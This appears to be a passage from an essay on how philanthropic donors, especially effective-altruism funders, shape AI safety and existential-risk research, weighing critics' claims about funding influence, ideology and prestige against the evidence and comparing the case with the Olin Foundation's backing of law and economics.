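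Defenders reply that the realistic alternative to donors' money was often no research, because established funders avoid subjects without a track record. This argument is strong for 2005, when the Future of Humanity Institute opened, but weaker now that AI safety is, in the words of the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra, a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Universities and governments could now fund more of the work, and donors no longer have to choose between funding people they agree with and leaving the subject unstudied.

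### How the field received its critics

Cremer described what happened to the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on effective altruism's main forum. More than 20 people reviewed drafts, and the published paper was version 28. She wrote that senior scholars told her and Kemp privately that people who criticised the movement's central figures could lose their funding, and that some tried to stop publication. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She added that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

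Several funders answered in the comments. William MacAskill offered to help find money for more critical work. Another grantmaker wrote that such criticism would not count as "a black mark" in funding decisions. A third commenter wrote that anyone who had predicted retaliation "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

This is one side's account of one paper, and it gives no names, so outsiders can't check it. It is decent evidence that some senior people were afraid, but not that any funder punished anyone. The fear still matters, because a researcher on a two-year contract may not want to test whether a funder's promise is sincere. Some of the hostility may also have been about the paper's quality. One commenter who wanted more diverse funders thought the paper covered too much and ignored obvious replies.

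Donor-funded institutes have published strong criticism. The Global Priorities Institute published David Thorstad's argument against assigning astronomical value to reducing existential risk. Cremer and Kemp cite two of the institute's papers, one co-written by Thorstad, when they argue against relying on expected value for the distant future. Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished their critique as a chapter in an anthology on global risk.

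These examples refute the claim that donors allowed only agreement, but they don't show how many critics kept quiet. Cremer says many effective altruists thanked her privately for writing something they would not have dared to write.

### Shared beliefs and a close community

Some critics think beliefs explain more than money does. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven of these beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute DAIR presents on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that these beliefs motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. They also trace the beliefs back to eugenics.

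Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, said in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that companies normally pursue profit, but that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were also influenced by the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or disaster. Without these ideologies, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now."

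Gebru and Torres trace connections between people and ideas. This method can show that the founders knew the movement's arguments and people, and there is plenty of evidence that they did. It is much less suited to showing what would have happened without the movement. Computer scientists had hoped to build human-level AI since the 1950s, and in 1965, more than 20 years before the first issue of *Extropy*, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design still better machines.

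In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, because it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. It is a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks, since it groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want to stop it.

Even a correct history of the ideas would not show that they were false, though it could suggest which assumptions to check. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, and scientists still use his statistical methods because they work.

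In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors studied how the community maintains itself by looking at four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

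Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was funding the field. Some grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester. According to Ahmed, the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideology behind it. This suggests that a donor can bring outsiders into a field without first persuading them of its ideology, although she did not say how many professors she meant or whether their research changed.

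The study describes the community in detail but by design leaves out parallel groups, such as researchers who study the present harms of AI. It therefore can't show that AI safety is more insular than other specialities. Scholars in many other fields read the same journals, go to the same conferences and marry one another too.

Both papers appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. They wanted a supportive process because reviewers elsewhere had discouraged papers that openly discussed power. They may have been right about those reviewers, but approval from fellow contributors is weak evidence of quality, for the same reason that approval from a transhumanist journal was.

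### Whether a university's name hides the donor

The experiments on prestige suggest that a famous affiliation can lead reviewers to judge a paper more favorably. None of them measured whether it also makes readers think the work is more independent of its funders. That effect is plausible, since even some of the professors who took FTX money apparently knew little about the donor, and their readers would have known less.

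Universities usually disclose large gifts. Oxford announced Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million gift, and the new group at the London School of Economics named Good Ventures as its funder. But newspapers that quote "an Oxford philosopher" rarely say who pays the philosopher's salary, so most of the people this information might affect don't see it.

A university can also make research somewhat more independent in practice. Outside academics sat on the Future of Humanity Institute's appointment panels, and journal referees had no duty to its donors. Peer review is only a partial check, but it exposes arguments to people who may dislike them.

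Transformer reports that many AI safety researchers now publish on their own forums or post papers online before any review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. This work usually has no university's name on it, so the critics' worry that donors use universities to make their views look independent applies to a shrinking share of the research.

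Researchers who leave universities can still face conflicts of interest. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for unflattering implications. Nonprofits avoid that kind of control but often depend on the same donors as the university centres. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan.

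### Whether the public gives the views too much credit

Ord's estimate that humanity faces a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is probably the critics' best example. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, although it also includes outcomes such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. They accept that he gave numbers to communicate his views clearly, but think the numbers look more scientific than they are. Many readers probably did give the figure more weight than Ord's evidence could support. It is much harder to know whether they did so because he worked at Oxford or because "one in six" is memorable.

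Influence on governments is easier to document. Cremer and Kemp note that Boris Johnson referred to Ord while prime minister, and that a report by the UN secretary-general discussed existential risks. But influence is excessive only if the ideas don't merit it, and reducing the risk of another pandemic, for example, is worthwhile on almost any view of ethics.

For a long time, a university's name did little to make alignment research credible to other academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most of his colleagues considered the field "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

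AI's recent progress suggests that those academics underrated the field's warnings, but it doesn't strengthen the claim that the distant future matters more than almost anything in the present. The public could easily underrate one of the donors' views and overrate another, so the critics need to make their case about each view separately.

### What the Olin Foundation's money achieved

Donors with a political aim have changed an academic field before. One such field is law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to study legal rules, for example by asking which liability rule would prevent accidents most cheaply. The political scientist Steven Teles traces the field's growth in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), using interviews and internal documents from organisations involved.

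The John M. Olin Foundation, set up by a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, wanted free-market ideas to have more influence in leading American law schools. Its director, James Piereson, told Teles that a dean would have refused money for conservative constitutional law but would have been much more open to law and economics. Piereson thought law and economics appeared neutral but was likely to favour free markets and limited government. In this case, the donor did plan to use academic respectability in the way critics fear.

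The foundation spent tens of millions of dollars on programmes at Harvard, Yale, Chicago and other universities, and closed in 2005, as it had always intended. The field continued because law schools had hired professors in it, and some of their students became professors too.

Law and economics already had academic standing when Olin supported it, however. Ronald Coase had published its most famous article in 1960, and Richard Posner its leading textbook in 1973. Guido Calabresi, one of its founders, was a liberal. Economists could check the reasoning, and scholars used the method to defend some regulations as well as to attack others. Olin's money made the field grow faster and reach better universities, but it did not give the donor control over what everyone concluded.

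Conservative foundations and companies helped pay for short economics courses for federal judges, which the law professor Henry Manne ran from universities. In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the courses. They found that judges who had attended used more economic language, ruled more conservatively in economic cases and decided against regulatory agencies more often. This comparison is much better evidence of influence than a list of donations, but it doesn't show whether the new rulings were better or worse.

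Teles's history makes the Future of Humanity Institute look like an inefficient way to buy academic credibility. Olin funded law schools that already had permanent professors and students to teach, while Open Philanthropy put millions into an institute whose staff were on short contracts and which no longer exists. Berkeley's centre is closer to Olin's model because its leading members already had permanent posts. However, Teles's history covers only one movement, and nobody knows how law and economics would have done without Olin.

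### Safeguards

Cremer proposed that effective altruism break up its large funding bodies, make each organisation less dependent on them, publish how it decides on grants, protect whistleblowers and pay for critical work. Some organisations are already trying to diversify their funding. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want each donor to provide only a minority of their money, and it has occasionally offered to match what they raise elsewhere.

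Having more donors protects a centre less if their money comes from the same source. Suppose a centre gets a fifth of its income from each of five donors, and four of them hold all their wealth in AI shares. If the shares fall by 80% and those four cut their giving in proportion, the centre loses 64% of its income. The four might also share an interest in what the centre says about AI companies.

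Funding terms can prevent a donor from suppressing results it dislikes, but they don't stop it from choosing the subject. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, research teams funded under the commitment keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative or inconclusive results. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists directions the company finds promising, though it welcomes others. The company pays in credits for its own product, so the grants don't help researchers who need a different tool.

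Cremer and Kemp also recommend separating estimates of risk from ethical arguments about the future, and giving ordinary citizens a say by putting policy proposals to citizens' assemblies. They cite mathematical work suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of more able but similar people, and climate assemblies that recommended far-reaching policies. This evidence is about solving problems and making public decisions, so it doesn't show that an assembly would choose better research projects than a grantmaker. One commenter also objected that future generations can't take part in an assembly.

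Naming the donor is the simplest safeguard, and researchers in other fields have tested it. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials. Disclosing that a drug company had paid for a trial made the doctors trust it less, whether it was well or badly designed.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. So a reader who learns that a donor paid for a paper still can't tell how far to discount it. They would learn more from a researcher with a different funder who had examined the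 same claim.
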